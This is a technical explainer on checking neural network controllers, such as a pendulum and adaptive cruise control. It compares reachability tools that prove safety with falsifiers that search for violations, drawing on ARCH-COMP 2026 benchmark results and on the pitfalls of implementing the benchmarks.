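# Running reachability tools and falsifiers on the same neural network controllers

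## Neural controllers, reachability tools and falsifiers

A neural controller is a neural network that reads the state of a physical system and outputs a control action, such as the torque of a motor or the acceleration of a car. Engineers train these networks to imitate a conventional controller or by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation), but neither method guarantees how the network will behave in states it didn't encounter during training. Reachability tools address this by trying to prove that the controlled system meets a requirement from every starting state in a given set. Falsifiers simulate the system repeatedly, looking for a run that violates the requirement. An engineer can use both on the same controller, but a search that finds no violation is much weaker evidence than a proof, which causes much of the difficulty in comparing the tools.

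### A pendulum as the running example

Picture a rod that stands upright on a hinge, with a ball at its upper end and a motor in the hinge. Left alone, it falls over. A network reads the angle and speed of the rod and sets the motor's torque to hold it up. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, include this system among twelve test problems for reachability tools. Write θ for the angle from upright (in radians), ω for the angular velocity and u for the torque. With their values for mass, length, friction and gravity, the equations of motion come down to

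θ' = ω
ω' = 2 sin θ + 8u

The term 2 sin θ is gravity, which pulls the rod further from upright, and 8u is the motor. (The benchmark sets friction to zero and gravity to 1, so the numbers do not describe a rod on Earth.)

These equations are the plant, the physical system that the controller acts on. Plant and controller together form the closed loop: the network's output changes the motion, and the motion changes what the network reads next. With x for the state (θ, ω) and N for the network, the loop is

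x'(t) = f(x(t), u), where u = N(x(t_k)) for t_k ≤ t < t_(k+1)

A digital controller samples the state at time t_k, computes one output and keeps that output constant until the next sample. Engineers call this sample-and-hold. The time between two outputs is the control period, here 0.05 s.

Checking the loop with software also requires an initial set, a horizon and a specification. The initial set contains the starting states that the analysis must cover. For the pendulum it is a box, with the angle between 1.0 and 1.175 and the angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. The horizon is the length of time the check covers, which is 1 s, or 20 control periods. The specification is the requirement every run must meet, which is that the angle stays between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s to 1 s. Every run starts at an angle of 1 (about 57 degrees) or more, so the controller has half a second to pull the rod back.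 With the motor off, a rod that started with the largest angle and velocity in the box would reach an angle of roughly 1.5 by then.

Whether the analysis includes the sample-and-hold can change the result. The reachability tool immrax supports only continuous feedback, in which the network updates the torque at every instant. Sasaki and colleagues report that, with continuous feedback, a run from the upper corner of the box fails to enter the safe range within 0.5 s. Three other tools keep the 0.05 s hold and prove the specification for the whole box. Both results may be correct, because the tools analysed different closed loops. A hold of 0.05 s is a small change, so the controller presumably passes by a thin margin.

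### Enclosing every run

The reachable set at time t contains all states that the closed loop can be in at that time when it starts anywhere in the initial set X₀:

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀ }

If every angle in R(t) lies between 0 and 1 for all t from 0.5 to 1, the specification holds for every run, including those nobody simulated. Computing R(t) exactly is generally infeasible for a nonlinear plant controlled by a neural network, so reachability tools compute an over-approximation, a set with a simpler shape that is guaranteed to contain R(t) and is usually larger.

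Suppose that at 0.5 s the true angles range from 0.85 to 0.97. A tool that encloses them in the interval from 0.80 to 0.99 proves safety at that instant, but a tool whose enclosure runs from 0.80 to 1.04 has to return "unknown" because it cannot tell that the angles between 1 and 1.04 occur in no real run. The controller is equally safe in both cases, and the results differ only because the first enclosure is tighter.

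For specifications that require the system to reach a goal, the enclosure must fit inside the goal region, rather than the safe range, at a time the specification allows.

### Searching for one failure

In *Introduction to Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, Sokolsky distinguishes verification, which constructs a proof that every behaviour of the system satisfies the property, from falsification, which systematically searches for counterexamples. A counterexample is a starting state or an input signal whose run violates the specification. For the pendulum, it would be one pair of angle and velocity from the initial box. In other problems, it is a signal over time, such as a driver's use of throttle and brake.

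A falsifier only needs to run simulations of the system and observe the output, so Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, can treat such methods without examining the controller's internals. The falsifier returns a counterexample, or it returns nothing if it uses up its simulation budget (the maximum number of simulations allowed per trial) without finding one.

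The specification says that for every x(0) in X₀, the run from x(0) meets the requirement, so one violating run refutes it. If a falsifier finds no violation in ten thousand runs, the specification is still unproved, because the box holds infinitely many starts and a violation can lie between the ones the falsifier tried. For example, if the bad starts fill one thousandth of the box, 1,500 starts picked at random miss all of them with probability 0.999^1500, or about 22%. Proving the specification from a finite number of runs requires a bound on how far neighbouring runs can drift apart, and computing such a bound means enclosing sets of states, as reachability tools do.

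A falsifier can miss violations that exist, as the 2026 competition results for falsifiers show. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) tested tools on a line of five cars. The falsifier controls the throttle and brake of the first car, and a fixed algorithm, not a neural controller, drives the rest. For one requirement on the gap between the last two cars, uniform random search found no violation in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each. CRLFal, a falsifier that uses reinforcement learning to choose its inputs, found violations in eight of ten trials, after about 44 simulations on average in those eight. Random search therefore missed the fault in up to 15,000 simulations, and CRLFal missed it in two trials.

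### Three verdicts

A counterexample may not be a real violation, because simulators round numbers and approximate the motion in small steps. A run that barely crosses a limit in simulation might stay within it in exact mathematics. A validated simulation encloses a single run in a guaranteed error bound. If the whole enclosure lies outside the safe set at a time when the system must be safe, the violation is real.

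Several reachability tools use this to look for failures as well as proofs. CORA, a MATLAB tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs, and if one of them violates the specification it re-checks that run with reachability analysis. JuliaReach, written in the Julia language, picks a starting point and computes an enclosure around its run. The competition's reachability category therefore works with three verdicts:

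- **Verified**: the tool proved the specification for the whole initial set.
- **Falsified**: the tool found a counterexample.
- **Unknown**: the tool achieved neither.

A falsifier used alone can reach only the last two. All three appear in the results that Sasaki and colleagues give for the pendulum and for a harder relative with two links and two motors. (CROWN-Reach, in the table below, is a reachability tool from the University of Illinois.)

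| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | verified | verified | verified |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | verified | verified |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | falsified | falsified | falsified |

The labels in quotation marks come from the benchmark. The "more robust" controller fails partly because it faces tighter limits. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both found its failure from the same corner of the initial set, where all four state variables take their highest values.

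CORA's "unknown" in the middle row is consistent with the two proofs beside it, because CORA's enclosure was too loose on a problem where the other tools, with their settings, computed a tight enough one. If one tool returned "verified" and another "falsified" for the same closed loop and specification, at least one of them would be wrong, so the first thing to check when verdicts conflict is whether the problems were the same. The problems were different in the case of immrax and the single pendulum.

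Better engineering cannot eliminate "unknown" results entirely. According to the University of Trieste's *STL Falsification* lecture slides, verification in its most general form is undecidable, so no algorithm can always reach a correct yes or no. On benchmarks of this size, though, loose enclosures seem to be the more common cause, since one tool often finds a proof where another returns "unknown".

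### Temporal logic and robustness

Both kinds of tool need a requirement without ambiguity, and "keep the pendulum up" leaves open how far up and from when. Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on signals over time. Falsifiers commonly take their specifications in this form, and two of its operators are enough to follow most of the benchmarks:

- always_[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment from a to b.
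- eventually_[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment from a to b.

The pendulum's specification is then always_[0.5,1] (0 ≤ θ ≤ 1). A requirement that the rod swing closer to upright at least once in the same period would be eventually_[0.5,1] (θ ≤ 0.5). The operators can also be nested, with the inner window measured from each moment of the outer one. For example, one requirement on the line of cars is always_[0,70] eventually_[0,30] (gap ≥ 15), which means that from every moment of the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must reach 15 within the next 30 seconds.

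A formula of this kind is either true or false of a given run, which is too little information to guide a search. Robustness is a signed margin that measures how far the run is from violating the formula. Prabhu and Savaliya state the convention that a positive value implies that the run satisfies the formula and a negative value implies a violation. The margin is calculated by following the structure of the formula. For θ ≤ 1 the margin is 1 − θ, and for θ ≥ 0 it is θ. If both must hold, the margin is the smaller of the two. For "always" it is the minimum over the operator's window, and for "eventually" it is the maximum.

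Take a made-up run of the pendulum and look at it every tenth of a second:

| Time (s) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle θ | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Margin, the smaller of θ and 1 − θ | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

On these six instants, the robustness of the "always" requirement is 0.08, the value at the first instant. A full calculation covers the whole window, including the time between the instants. If another run has an angle of 1.03 at 0.5 s and stays within the limit afterwards, its robustness is −0.03 and it is a counterexample. For the "eventually" requirement, the first run's robustness is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, the value at the last instant.

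Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America compare two signals that satisfy the same formula, one with robustness 5 and the other with 0.5. A true-or-false check would rate them equal, but a falsifier would have good reason to continue from the signal with 0.5, since a small change to it might push the value below zero. Most falsifiers simulate, compute the robustness, use the values so far to choose the next candidate, and stop at the first violation. However, each robustness value applies to only one run, so a robustness of 0.08 from one starting state gives no guarantee about the state next to it unless someone also bounds how quickly robustness can change across the box.

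### The ARCH-COMP competition

Much of the published evidence on both kinds of tool comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition attached to the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. (A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with discrete switches, such as gear changes.) Abate, Althoff and colleagues (2025) trace the competition back to 2017 in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. The participants choose the test problems themselves, under the principle "Everybody can propose, all should approve," given in ARCH's *Call for Participation* for 2025. Sasaki and colleagues concede that the compromises made in choosing problems may favour some tools over others, and they present their results as an unranked survey of what current tools can do. Khandait and colleagues also decline to name a winner, saying that no falsifier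 has a definitive advantage over the rest.

Reachability tools compete on neural controllers in one category, AINNCS (Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems). CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in its eighth edition, in 2026, and the organisers ran all four on the same server. Falsifiers have a separate category, which had eight tools in 2026 and includes both neural and conventional controllers. Its participants run the experiments on their own machines, with ten trials per requirement because most of the algorithms are partly random, and submit the inputs that they claim cause a violation. An organiser then checks those inputs independently, where the validation software supports the model. Each category keeps its own list of benchmarks, and the two lists had no problems in common in 2026.

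## Which neural controllers both kinds of tool can run

The two ARCH-COMP categories share no problems, so no neural controller in the competition has results from both a reachability tool and a dedicated falsifier. The same was true in 2025. Anyone who wants both results has to move a problem from one category to the other or look in papers outside the competition.

### The AINNCS benchmarks

Sasaki and colleagues reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025. In the table below, controllers for the same plant have separate rows if their size, timing or limits differ. "5 × 20" means five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The number of control steps is the horizon divided by the control period.

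| Benchmark | State variables | Network | Control period | Control steps | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 0.1 s | 50 | keep a safe distance |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 3 layers, width not stated | 1 s | 20 | stay in a box |
| TORA, two other controllers | 4 | 3 × 20 | 0.5 s | 10 | reach a region |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 0.2 s | 50 | reach a region |
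| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | nine networks of 5 × 20 | 1 s | 10 | avoid a near collision |
| Single pendulum | 2 | not stated | 0.05 s | 20 | stay in a range from 0.5 s on |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | not stated | 0.05 s | 20 | stay in a box |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | not stated | 0.02 s | 20 | stay in a smaller box |
| Airplane | 12 | not stated | 0.1 s | 20 | stay within limits |
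| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 0.1 s | 30 | avoid a region |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 0.1 s | 50 | reach an altitude band and stay |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 1 s | 40 | obey a speed limit that depends on distance |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64, two controllers | 0.2 s | 30 | avoid an obstacle, then reach a goal |
| CartPole | 4 | not stated | 0.02 s | 500 | balance a pole by 8 s and keep it there |

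TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside it. VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend, and it chooses which network to use based on which of nine advisories it gave last. ReLU is the function max(0, z), which many networks apply at each neuron.

The networks are small. Sasaki and colleagues put the upper limit at a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and they call the architectures "fairly simple". They don't give the sizes of the pendulum, airplane and CartPole networks, but readers can find them in the network files that the organisers publish. The number of control steps ranges from 10 to 500. CartPole has 500, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that its frequent control steps make the enclosures too loose for most tools.

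*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) describes the category's first edition, which had three tools (NNV, Sherlock and Verisig) and five benchmarks. By 2026 the number of benchmarks had more than doubled, but only four tools took part, none of them from the original three. The organisers kept the 2025 problems for another year because several remain open.

### The neural models in the falsification category

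The falsification category has eight models or families of models in 2026. Five of them have conventional controllers: an automatic transmission, an engine's fuel control, the line of five cars, an F-16 and a pacemaker. The table shows the other three, with the input signals that Khandait and colleagues prescribe in the stricter of the competition's two settings.

| Model | What the trained part does | Free input | Horizon | Requirement |
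|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levitating magnet (NN) | controls the magnet's position | target position from 1 to 3, in three constant segments | 40 | settle near the target after each change |
| Levitating magnet (NNx) | the same controller | target position from 1.95 to 2.05 | 40 | rise above 3.2, then settle near 2 on a fixed timetable |
| Steam condenser (SC) | controls the condenser, with a recurrent network | one signal from 3.99 to 4.01, in 20 segments | 35 s | pressure between 87 and 87.5 from 30 s to 35 s |
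| Synthetic models (SB1 to SB5) | imitates a whole system | one or two signals from 0 to 1, with at least 6 s between jumps | 24 s | five different formulas |

The settling requirement for the magnet applies whenever the position is off target by more than 0.005 + 0.03 × |target|. The controller then has two seconds to bring the position back within that tolerance, where it must remain for one second. For targets from 1 to 3, the tolerance ranges from 0.035 to 0.095.

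SB1 to SB5 don't contain a neural controller. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced them to ease a shortage of falsification benchmarks. A program called FalBenchGen generates each one by training a model on input and output signals that satisfy a chosen formula. The trained model represents the entire system, turning input signals into output signals, so there is no separate plant for a controller to act on. We can therefore learn about a falsifier from the violations it finds in these benchmarks, but not about neural control.

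That leaves two neural controllers, the magnet's and the condenser's. *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019) already lists both, so the category has no more neural controllers now than it had that year, when AINNCS began.

### Why the lists do not overlap

Neither controller appears among the AINNCS problems in 2025 or 2026, since neither category changed its benchmarks between those years. Some problems in the two lists are only superficially similar. Both lists include an aircraft and cars that follow one another, but in the falsification models a finite-state machine (a set of modes with rules for switching between them) flies the F-16's manoeuvres, and a fixed algorithm drives the following cars.

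The result tables therefore cannot be compared row by row. Three reachability tools proved the single pendulum safe, and several falsifiers found violations of the magnet's requirement in all ten trials. These results concern different plants, networks and requirements, so they are not evidence that either kind of tool is better.

The cause is mostly how the problems in each category are written down. The AINNCS organisers share each plant as plain code, such as a MATLAB function, so participants can copy the differential equations from it. They share the networks in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, except for two of the TORA controllers. The starting states form a box, and in most of the problems only the starting state can vary.

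A falsifier can easily work with that by simulating the equations with the network in the loop and searching the box for a bad starting state. The box has two dimensions for the pendulum, four for cruise control and six for the quadrotor, where half of the twelve state variables start at exactly zero. These search spaces are modest by the category's standards, since the condenser has 20 free values (one for each segment of its input signal) and the line of cars has 40. Falsifiers already search over starting states in the F-16 problem, which has no input signal and varies only the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw.

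Running reachability tools on falsification problems is harder than the reverse. Falsification problems are executable models, mostly block diagrams in MathWorks' Simulink. Ernst and colleagues cite the "complexity and unclear semantics" of such models as the reason many falsifiers only observe inputs and outputs. A reachability tool needs equations whose solutions it can enclose. To analyse the magnet, someone would have to derive those equations from the block diagram, check that they describe the same system, and then enclose the runs for every target signal that the rules allow. The condenser adds another obstacle because its network is recurrent and carries a memory from one step to the next, while all AINNCS controllers are feedforward networks, whose output depends only on the current input.

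Free choices during a run are hard for reachability tools to handle, even when the plant is simple. The VerticalCAS pilot may answer many of the advisories with any of three accelerations, which allows up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences over ten steps. Sasaki and colleagues let tools that cannot cover all of these assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach were run with both rules, and JuliaReach with the middle one. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach verify the system under the first rule and falsify it under the second. A proof under either rule does not cover a pilot who mixes them.

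A small disturbance acts on the unicycle's speed. JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover a disturbance that changes during the run. Covering a signal with 20 freely chosen segments, as in the condenser, would be much harder.

The reasons AINNCS problems haven't moved to the falsification category are probably practical. Khandait and colleagues report growing interest in Python models and plan to revise the rules to admit both these models and tools that don't work with Simulink. AINNCS specifications are in a plain text file, and no standard format combines the plant, the network, the control period and the requirement, so someone has to assemble each problem by hand before a falsifier can run it.

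### Simulation inside the reachability tools

Within AINNCS, reachability analysis and falsification are both applied to the same networks. CORA and JuliaReach look for violations as well as proofs, and CROWN-Reach includes a sampling-based falsifier. For most benchmarks, CORA starts a proof only after a small number of random runs of the same closed loop have found no violation.

These searches found violations in three benchmarks: the "more robust" double pendulum, the airplane and several cases of VerticalCAS. Six of the airplane's state variables can start anywhere between 0 and 1. When JuliaReach started all six at 1, the airplane drifted too far sideways within seven control periods, or 0.7 s. CORA and CROWN-Reach also falsified the airplane problem.

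Violations that turn up at a corner or in a few random runs are easy to find, though. Going by their descriptions in the competition, none of the AINNCS tools uses robustness to steer its simulations, and Sasaki and colleagues don't say how many runs each tool tried. The results show that a search that takes little compute is worthwhile before a proof, but not how a dedicated falsifier would do on a violation confined to a small part of the box.

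The quadrotor and the docking spacecraft are more informative because JuliaReach's simulations suggested that both controllers were correct, but its enclosures were too loose to prove it. CORA and CROWN-Reach then proved the quadrotor's specification, confirming the simulation results. No tool has proved the docking specification for the full initial set, and nobody has published a violation in the competition either.

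### Falsifiers on learned controllers

Outside the competition, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, ran two MATLAB falsifiers, Breach and S-TaLiRo, on a much larger collection of neural controllers. They took nine Simulink systems, including cruise control, a steam condenser and an engine's fuel control, and trained networks by deep reinforcement learning to replace the conventional controllers. They ran each falsifier with two search algorithms, giving each algorithm 30 trials per controller and up to 300 simulations per trial.

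The table gives the number of trials, out of 30, in which each algorithm found a violation of the hard safety requirement. DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and A2C are the reinforcement learning algorithms that trained the networks.

| System and controller | Breach, GNM | Breach, CMAES | S-TaLiRo, SA | S-TaLiRo, SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
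| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Condenser, conventional | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Condenser, DDPG, PPO and A2C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fuel control rows show how risky it is to rely on one falsifier. On the PPO and A2C networks, Breach's GNM algorithm succeeded in every trial, after about seven simulations on average, while both S-TaLiRo algorithms failed in every trial. On the conventional controller, the results were reversed. GNM may have done better on the networks because it tries extreme inputs early. Ernst and colleagues describe a competition set-up of Breach in which GNM starts with up to 64 inputs that take only their highest and lowest values, and a network with a fault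 at such an extreme would fail almost at once. Song and colleagues don't test this explanation.

They conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for systems with learned controllers. The fuel control and cruise control results support that, since several algorithms missed violations that others found. The condenser results are harder to read. Four algorithms spent about 36,000 simulations on each of its three learned controllers and found nothing, which is what one would expect from a weak search and also from a safe controller. A proof could tell the two apart, but the system is a Simulink model with a free input signal, so it has the features that make a reachability tool hard to apply. (Song and colleagues also write that they ran falsifiers only on controllers that had survived 100 random simulations. The conventional condenser controller failed on the first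 simulation of every trial, so that rule can't have applied throughout.)

Their cruise control problem is similar to the one in AINNCS. Both require the distance to the car ahead to stay above a safe value, but they use different networks. In AINNCS, the lead car brakes in a fixed way and the check covers 5 s, starting from a box of states. In the Simulink version, the lead car's acceleration is a free input signal and the requirement covers a time window ten times as long. The violations that Breach found therefore don't contradict the AINNCS proofs.

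### AINNCS plants in other verification papers

Reachability researchers have reused AINNCS plants more directly. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) took four systems from the 2020 edition and trained additional networks for them. OVERT works in discrete time, where the state jumps from one step to the next. It replaces each nonlinear function in the plant, such as a sine, with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, which are made of straight pieces. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so the whole loop becomes a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

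A solver can then compute the lowest and highest value of each state variable some steps ahead, which gives a box around the reachable set. It can also check whether any initial state leads to an unsafe state. If none does, the specification holds for the discrete-time system. If the solver finds one, the counterexample may be spurious, because the bounds allow some behaviour that the real plant lacks. Simulating the real loop from that initial state would show whether the violation is real, so OVERT could propose candidates for a falsifier to check.

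The table compares the OVERT problems with the 2026 versions of the same plants. OVERT's car has the same equations as the AINNCS unicycle but no disturbance.

| Plant | Hidden layers in OVERT | Steps in OVERT | AINNCS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 × 25 and 2 × 50 | 25 | size not stated, 20 steps |
| TORA | 3 × 25, 3 × 50 and 3 × 100 | 15 | 3 layers (ReLU), 20 steps |
| Car or unicycle | 1 × 100, 1 × 200 and 1 × 300 | 10 | 1 × 500, 50 steps |
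| Cruise control | layers of 3, 20, 20 and 20 | 55 | 5 × 20, 50 steps |

TORA is the benchmark on which the two kinds of tool come closest to sharing a network. Sidrane and colleagues took their largest TORA network from the work by Dutta and others that Sasaki and colleagues cite for the benchmark, and the initial boxes are identical. The AINNCS ReLU controller is therefore probably the same 3 × 100 network. However, a proof for one problem doesn't carry over to the other, because the specifications differ. OVERT's 15 steps of 0.1 s cover 1.5 s and constrain only the cart's position, whereas the AINNCS specification covers 20 s, with a new control output every second, and constrains all four state variables.

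Sidrane and colleagues trained the two smaller TORA networks to imitate the largest one. The task therefore stays nearly constant as the size changes, and differences in computing time come mainly from the network. These three networks would also be suitable for testing whether the number of simulations a falsifier runs depends on network size, and the AINNCS list has no equivalent set.

NNV, one of the three tools from the first AINNCS edition, belongs to the same line of work. The AINNCS cruise control equations come from a 2019 paper by Tran and others, several of whom also wrote the NNV tool paper. Sidrane and colleagues describe NNV's method as computing, one step at a time, polytopes (shapes with flat faces) that contain the reachable states. Excess size in one step carries over to the next, and OVERT counters this by keeping several steps in a single program. *Polyhedral Enclosures*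 (2025) presents a newer algorithm, OvertPoly, which also encodes a discrete-time plant and its network as mixed-integer programs.

### Choosing a controller for both tools

The easiest way to get both results is to take an AINNCS problem and write a simulator for it. The single pendulum is a good first choice because its initial set has only two dimensions, which lets an engineer also simulate a fine grid of starting states and plot where the margin is smallest. Three tools have proved the specification, so a falsifier that reports a violation is probably running a different problem, such as one with a different control period.

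The airplane and the "more robust" double pendulum allow the opposite check, because a falsifier should find their violations. Both fail from the highest corner of the initial set, so a search that begins with corners will succeed in its first few simulations. That success confirms that the set-up works but is only a weak test of the search.

The navigation benchmark suits a comparison between controllers because it has two networks with the same plant and specification, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified both, but the second was much easier to verify, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. Running a falsifier on both could help show whether the networks also differ in other ways, for instance in the lowest robustness it can reach, or only in how tightly a tool can enclose them.

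The docking spacecraft is the best candidate for testing an open question. CORA and JuliaReach both return "unknown" for it, and JuliaReach can prove the specification only after the range of initial velocities is halved. A falsifier would search over four numbers, and the most promising region is the faster starts that JuliaReach's proof excludes.

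## Giving both tools the same problem

Everyone who runs a tool on an AINNCS benchmark first has to turn the benchmark's description into code, and their implementations can differ in ways that change the verdict. Adaptive cruise control is a good benchmark to start with because its description has few ambiguities.

### Adaptive cruise control

Two cars drive in the same lane. The front one, the lead car, brakes, and the network controls the one behind, the ego car. Write x for a car's position, v for its velocity, a for its acceleration and c for the acceleration command it receives. Each car follows the same equations:

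x' = v
v' = a
a' = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The last term is air drag. The other two terms in that line make the acceleration follow the command with a lag of about half a second. The lead car's command is −2 for the whole run. Every 0.1 s the network receives a set speed of 30, a desired time gap of 1.4 s, the ego car's velocity, the distance between the cars and their relative velocity. It then outputs the ego car's command.

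| | Initial position | Initial velocity | Initial acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 90 to 110 | 32 to 32.2 | 0 |
| Ego car | 10 to 11 | 30 to 30.2 | 0 |

With D_rel = x_lead − x_ego for the distance and D_safe = 10 + 1.4 v_ego for the safe distance, the specification is always_[0,5] (D_rel ≥ D_safe). A reachability tool has to show that the inequality holds everywhere in its enclosure at every time up to 5 s. A falsifier needs the robustness of a single run:

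ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 5 of (D_rel(t) − D_safe(t))

It then varies the four uncertain starting values to make ρ as small as possible.

The margin at time zero gives a quick check of the code. The smallest initial distance is 90 − 11 = 79, and the largest initial safe distance is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28. Both occur in the same starting state, so the smallest initial margin is 79 − 52.28 = 26.72. Since ρ is a minimum over the whole run, including its start, no run from that state can have a robustness above this value. A simulator that returns a higher one for that state contains a mistake, such as a wrong bound.

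Finding no violation on this problem is also a weak test of a falsifier, because the network would have to make the ego car speed up to violate the specification. Suppose the ego car ignored the lead car and held its speed at 30.2. In 5 s the lead car would slow to about 23 and cover about 139, while the ego car would cover 151. Starting from the worst state, the distance between them would shrink from 79 to about 67, still about 15 more than the safe distance.

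Sasaki and colleagues describe the specification as a check for a collision within 5 s, but the formula is stricter. A run violates it if the cars are 50 apart when the safe distance is 52. Someone who coded D_rel > 0 from that description would be searching for a much rarer event than the one the reachability tools rule out. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, give the same equations, box and formula, so verdicts from the two years concern the same problem.

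The cruise control network's output goes straight into the plant, but some other benchmarks need an extra step that is easy to miss. For TORA, the user has to subtract 10 from the ReLU controller's output and multiply the output of the other two controllers by 11. For the unicycle, the user has to subtract 20 from both outputs. Without these corrections, the simulator still runs, but it simulates a different closed loop and will probably find violations everywhere.

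### The single pendulum

The pendulum's angle has to stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 s to 1 s, so the robustness to minimise is

ρ = min over 0.5 ≤ t ≤ 1 of min(θ(t), 1 − θ(t))

The starting angles range from 1.0 to 1.175, so almost every starting state is outside the permitted band. This is not a violation, because the requirement only applies from 0.5 s. If someone enters 0 instead of 0.5 as the start of the window, the mistake is easy to notice, because the falsifier will report a counterexample after the first simulation of every trial.

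A window that opens one sample too early is harder to spot. The rod is presumably still swinging towards upright at 0.5 s, so its angle is slightly larger at 0.49 s, and a run that enters the band just in time would wrongly count as a failure. The window should run from control period 10 to 20.

The initial box depends on the source. In *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023) use angles from 1.0 to 1.2, a range that they say matches the competition report they worked from. They also drop the safety requirement and only compute reachable sets. A violating run that starts at 1.19 would be a counterexample for their box but not for the 2026 benchmark. (They describe the network as having two hidden layers of 25 ReLU neurons, which the 2026 competition report leaves out.)

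### Sample-and-hold or continuous feedback

The pendulum is also the benchmark that three tools verify with the 0.05 s hold, while immrax finds a violation with continuous feedback. The method behind immrax explains why its developers analyse a different loop. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, define the closed loop as

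x'(t) = f(x(t), N(x(t)), w)

where w is a disturbance. Under sample-and-hold, N would act on x(t_k) instead of x(t).

A rough estimate shows how 0.05 s could matter. From the upper corner of the box, where the angle is 1.175 and the velocity is 0.2, bringing the rod down to an angle of 1 within half a second takes an average torque of about −0.5. Suppose the torque begins at −0.7 and weakens as the rod comes closer to upright. Under sample-and-hold, the applied torque is on average 0.025 s out of date, so the stronger early pull lasts a little longer. Ignoring the motion's effect on the torque, this delay changes the angle at 0.5 s by about 8 × 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.1 times the difference between the initial and average torque, or 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02.

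The torques are invented, but the size of the effect is plausible, and a difference of 0.02 radians is enough to change the verdict if the controller has almost no margin. The effect would also explain why the held torque succeeds where continuous feedback fails.

Anyone who writes a simulator for this benchmark can use the disagreement to test it. No run from the box should violate the specification with the hold, but the run from the upper corner should miss the band at 0.5 s when the simulator evaluates the network at every integration step. If both modes give the same result, the simulator probably has an error in its feedback loop.

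immrax also verifies cruise control with continuous feedback, in agreement with the other three tools. The agreement is unsurprising on a problem with such a wide margin, but immrax's proof still does not cover a controller that updates every 0.1 s.

### Continuous time or fixed steps

All the AINNCS benchmarks except VerticalCAS have plants in continuous time. For tools that need discrete time, Sasaki and colleagues prescribe forward Euler steps:

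x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k)) Δt

Each Euler step uses the slope at its starting point for the whole step. For the pendulum, the new angle is θ + 0.05ω, so the torque doesn't affect the angle until the following step. A constant acceleration of −2.2 brings the rod from the upper corner to an angle of exactly 1 at 0.5 s, but ten Euler steps of 0.05 s end at about 1.03. The discrete pendulum could therefore violate a requirement that the continuous one meets, and when the margin is this thin, a verdict for one is weak evidence about the other.

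A falsifier can have the same problem if its simulator takes one Euler step per control period. Much smaller integration steps avoid it, as long as the torque still changes only every 0.05 s.

A plant can be discretised without losing the guarantee. Siefert and colleagues do this for their own pendulum, with a step of 0.1 s, using a second-order Taylor polynomial, which includes the curvature that Euler steps leave out. They then add a box that bounds everything the polynomial omits, up to 0.02 in the angle and 0.26 in the angular velocity per step. The resulting sets contain the true states at the sampling times, but a requirement that must also hold between samples needs a further argument.

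The sampling of the output also matters. The falsifier FalCAuN evaluates formulas only at discrete points, and Khandait and colleagues report that this is partly why the organisers' independent check could not confirm some of its results. FalCAuN can miss a brief violation of an "always" formula between two points, and it can report a false violation of an "eventually" formula if the run meets the goal only between two points.

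The unicycle's result can depend on the last sample. The vehicle must reach a region within 10 s, and in JuliaReach's simulations it does so only at the last moment. A falsifier that stops recording one sample early could therefore report every run as a counterexample. JuliaReach evaluates its enclosure at exactly 10 s, rather than over the last time interval, because this gives a more precise result.

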